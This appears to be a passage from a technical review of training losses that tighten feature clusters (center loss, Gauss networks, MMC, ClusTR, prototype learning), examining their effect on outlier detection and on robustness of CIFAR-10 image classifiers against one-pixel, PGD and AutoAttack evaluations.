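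Ming and colleagues also trained with each loss separately. Compactness alone gave an average AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.877 for both losses together. Adding dispersion improved detection on three of the five outlier sets and worsened it on the other two. Dispersion alone gave an AUROC of 0.541 and a classification accuracy of 2%, because nothing then pulled the images toward their centroids.

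### Why center loss can hurt detection

Center loss is a more direct way to tighten classes. It adds the squared distance between an input's features and its class centroid to the ordinary softmax loss:

$$L = L_{\text{softmax}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|h - \mu_y\|^2.$$

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested center loss with $\alpha = 0.01$ on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector used unit-length features from two layers. A small additional network, trained with some images of house numbers and random noise as example outliers, combined the features' Mahalanobis distance with two other scores.

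| Outliers | AUROC with center loss | AUROC without center loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Center loss raised classification accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but worsened detection on all three sets. The evidence is thin because the comparison uses one training run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with center loss, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five runs. The single run without center loss scored higher than all five, but that would happen about one time in six even if center loss made no difference.

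Ray reports that the ratio used to measure compactness rose from 2.5 to 7.5 with center loss. If this is between-class distance divided by within-class distance, as a figure caption indicates, the classes moved farther apart relative to their size. This casts doubt on Ray's suggestion that center loss squeezes the space between classes, where outliers would otherwise stand out.

Feature collapse is a more plausible problem. Suppose one feature measures the length of an animal's ear tufts. Pet cats average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a lynx, which the network has never seen, scores 4. If training shrinks this feature tenfold, the cats' standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the lynx scores 0.4. Its Mahalanobis distance is still 4, so the lynx is no harder to detect. But center loss is even lower if the feature is 0 for every cat. If the network achieves this by ignoring ear tufts, the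 lynx also scores 0, and no distance based on this feature can separate it from the cats.

Ray's other explanation is that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix unreliable. This could happen if the training features tighten more than the test features. If the standard deviation in some direction is 0.05 for training images but 0.5 for test images, that direction adds about 100 to a normal test image's squared Mahalanobis distance, instead of the expected 1. This can hide differences in other directions that really do distinguish outliers.

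These results fit DUQ's poor result on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, and they don't contradict those for CIDER, which hardly tightened the classes compared with the contrastive loss. But no experiment here varies tightness while holding the spacing of the centroids and the network's sensitivity fixed.

### Gauss networks and one-pixel attacks

To study robustness, Hess and colleagues tested the idea behind their theorem by retraining ordinary networks. They calculated the class means of a trained network's penultimate-layer features, then trained the network further to reduce the squared distance between each training input's features and its class mean. The resulting Gauss network uses their score $\exp(-d^2)$ as its confidence.

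They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 test images by changing a single pixel in each. These are the ranges over three runs:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Gauss | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, Gauss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 92.5–93.0% | 92.7–93.1% | 44–52% | 13–18% |
| ResNet18 | 94.4–95.0% | 94.2–94.8% | 33–34% | 5–7% |

The drop is large and appears in all six runs, but resistance to the attack may not explain all of it. Hess and colleagues don't state clearly whether an attack still counts as successful when the altered image's confidence falls below 0.1, their cutoff for outliers. If such attacks don't count, some of the drop comes from flagging altered images as outliers even though their predicted class changed.

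They argue that low confidence can't explain the result. Successful attacks on the Gauss networks had confidences spread almost evenly across the whole range, while those on ordinary networks mostly had softmax confidences between 0.5 and 1. A softmax threshold would therefore have to exceed 0.5 to reduce the attack rate. If the even spread continues below 0.1, flagging would hide only about a tenth of the successful attacks. But every distance above about 1.5 gives a confidence below 0.1, so far more of them could fall in that range.

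A softmax threshold above 0.5 is also practical. The ordinary ResNet18s had an average confidence of 0.98 on normal test images, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject at most 10% of them. Successful attacks had average confidences of only 0.76 to 0.79, so that threshold would probably catch many of them. The Gauss networks had average confidences of 0.70 to 0.81 on normal images, and the paper doesn't report how many of these images fell below 0.1. In the run with the lowest average, up to a third could have. A fair comparison would set thresholds so that both kinds of network reject the same share of normal images, and would count changed predictions separately from flagged ones.

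The one-pixel attack is also weak, because the attacker has to put the whole change into one of 1,024 pixels. Changing all three colour values of that pixel can still move the image a straight-line distance of up to 1.73, almost the same as the maximum of 1.74 under the standard limit of 8/255 per colour value. One-pixel attacks fooled ordinary ResNet-18s on about a third of images, whereas Alfarra and colleagues' PGD attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on every image.

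In their other test, Hess and colleagues used FGSM to alter handwritten digits. The Gauss networks lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the changes grew, but both eventually did badly. With larger changes, the Gauss networks' confidence in their mistakes approached 0.56, their average confidence on unaltered digits. By this measure, the altered digits looked about as typical of the wrong class as unaltered digits do of the right one.

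### Training losses meant to resist stronger attacks

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that softmax training does nothing to keep features in one place. Moving features farther from the decision boundary always lowers the softmax loss. With two classes, for example, the loss is 0.0067 when the correct logit leads by 5 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. Center loss counteracts this, but it can't replace the softmax loss, because the features and their centroids could all shrink to zero if center loss were used alone.

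Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss avoids this by fixing one centre $\mu_y^*$ per class before training, with the centres as far apart as possible:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \frac12\|h - \mu_y^*\|^2.$$

Moving the features outwards or shrinking them to zero doesn't lower this loss. Pang and colleagues expect the resulting dense clusters to improve robustness because robust learning seems to need more examples than ordinary learning, and a dense region has many examples close together. But moving features closer together doesn't add new images. The steep network described earlier has perfectly dense clusters and is no more robust than the smooth one.

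Alfarra and colleagues use a clustering loss that allows several clusters per class. Their method, ClusTR, starts from an ordinarily trained network, removes its last layer and trains the rest with the Magnet loss. For one input, this loss is

$$\left[\alpha + \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{d_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]_+,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest k-means centroid of the input's own class, the $d_j$ are the distances to the centroids of other classes, and $\sigma^2$ is roughly the average squared distance within clusters. The bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. If $\alpha = 1$, the second term is 1 and the only rival centroid has $d_j^2/2\sigma^2 = 10$, the sum is −8 and the loss is zero.

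They compared ClusTR with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 100 steps, ten random starts and a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Magnet loss from scratch | 83.14% | 22.54% |
| ClusTR | 87.34% | 47.76% |
| Free adversarial training (a faster version) | 85.96% | 46.19% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% |
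| One-step TRADES | 81.07% | 43.42% |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | 91.03% | 74.04% |

ClusTR, which trains only on normal images, slightly outperformed free adversarial training but not full TRADES. Measured robustness depended heavily on the starting point. The same clustering loss gave 22.54% when the network was trained from scratch and 47.76% when it was applied after ordinary training.

Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, replace the last layer with learned prototypes. For an input with features $h$, their loss compares its similarity $s$ to the prototype $m_y$ of its own class with its similarity to the closest prototype $m_i$ of each other class:

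$$\log\left[1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp\big(s(h, m_i) - s(h, m_y)\big)\right] + \lambda\|h - m_y\|.$$

The last term pulls the features towards the prototype. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with it kept 56.8% accuracy under FGSM and 31.56% under seven-step PGD, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 10.83% and 0.10%, respectively.

Accuracy was higher, at 44.86%, when PGD started from a random point within the limit. The starting point should matter little if the attack has enough steps to find the worst changes, so seven steps were probably too few.

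The prototypes didn't make attacks easy to detect either. Using the prototype network's confidence to separate PGD images from normal CIFAR-10 images gave an AUROC of 0.665. The ordinary network scored 0.279 because it was usually more confident about the attacked images. Flagging its most confident predictions instead would have given 0.721, better than the prototype network.

### How the gains held up

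PGD follows the gradient of a loss, so it can stall when that gradient vanishes, even if an adversarial input is nearby. Losses that use exponentials of distances are prone to this. For example, if a rival class has a score of $e^{-200}$, a computer normally rounds its probability to zero.

Alfarra and colleagues tried an attack that maximizes the Magnet loss instead of the usual softmax loss, which reduced the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 74.04% to 66.52%. They describe this drop as fairly small, but the attack may have had a similar weakness. The Magnet loss is cut off at exactly zero for well-clustered inputs, so if the attack kept that cutoff, it had no gradient to follow from many of them. Alfarra and colleagues explicitly don't claim robustness beyond PGD.

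*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provides a more reliable test that combines FAB, the gradient-free Square Attack, and two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. Croce and Hein re-evaluated CIFAR-10 defences with it, including three related to clustering. One is a network from Pang and colleagues' MMC paper. Another pulls features towards class prototypes at several layers. The third combines adversarial training with a triplet loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

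| Defence | Accuracy on normal images | Originally reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes at several layers | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| MMC paper | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

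The prototype defence lost almost all its robustness, while standard adversarial training and TRADES each lost only about three points. The network from the MMC paper lost 11.5 points, which left it at 43.48%. That remaining robustness may not be due to the MMC loss, because Pang and colleagues also tested the loss combined with training on attacked images, and the list doesn't show whether this network used both.

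Fostiropoulos and Itti tested their own network with AutoAttack, and it kept 11.09% accuracy while all their comparison networks fell to zero. That is still far less than their PGD results suggested. They don't name the dataset used in the AutoAttack test.

The list also gives a reason to doubt ClusTR's best result. The highest listed accuracy under AutoAttack was 65.88%, from a much larger network trained with additional data. ClusTR reported 66.52% with a ResNet-18 and a single attack step per training image. A result that high is possible, but it needs confirmation from a test like AutoAttack.

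The evidence for adversarial training is much stronger. On RobustBench, a 2020 network trained with a refined version of it has 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and ranks only 33rd for CIFAR-10. Pulling features together may still be useful as an addition. The network with the triplet loss scored 3.4 points higher under AutoAttack than a network of the same design with standard adversarial training, though other differences in training could account for some of that gain.
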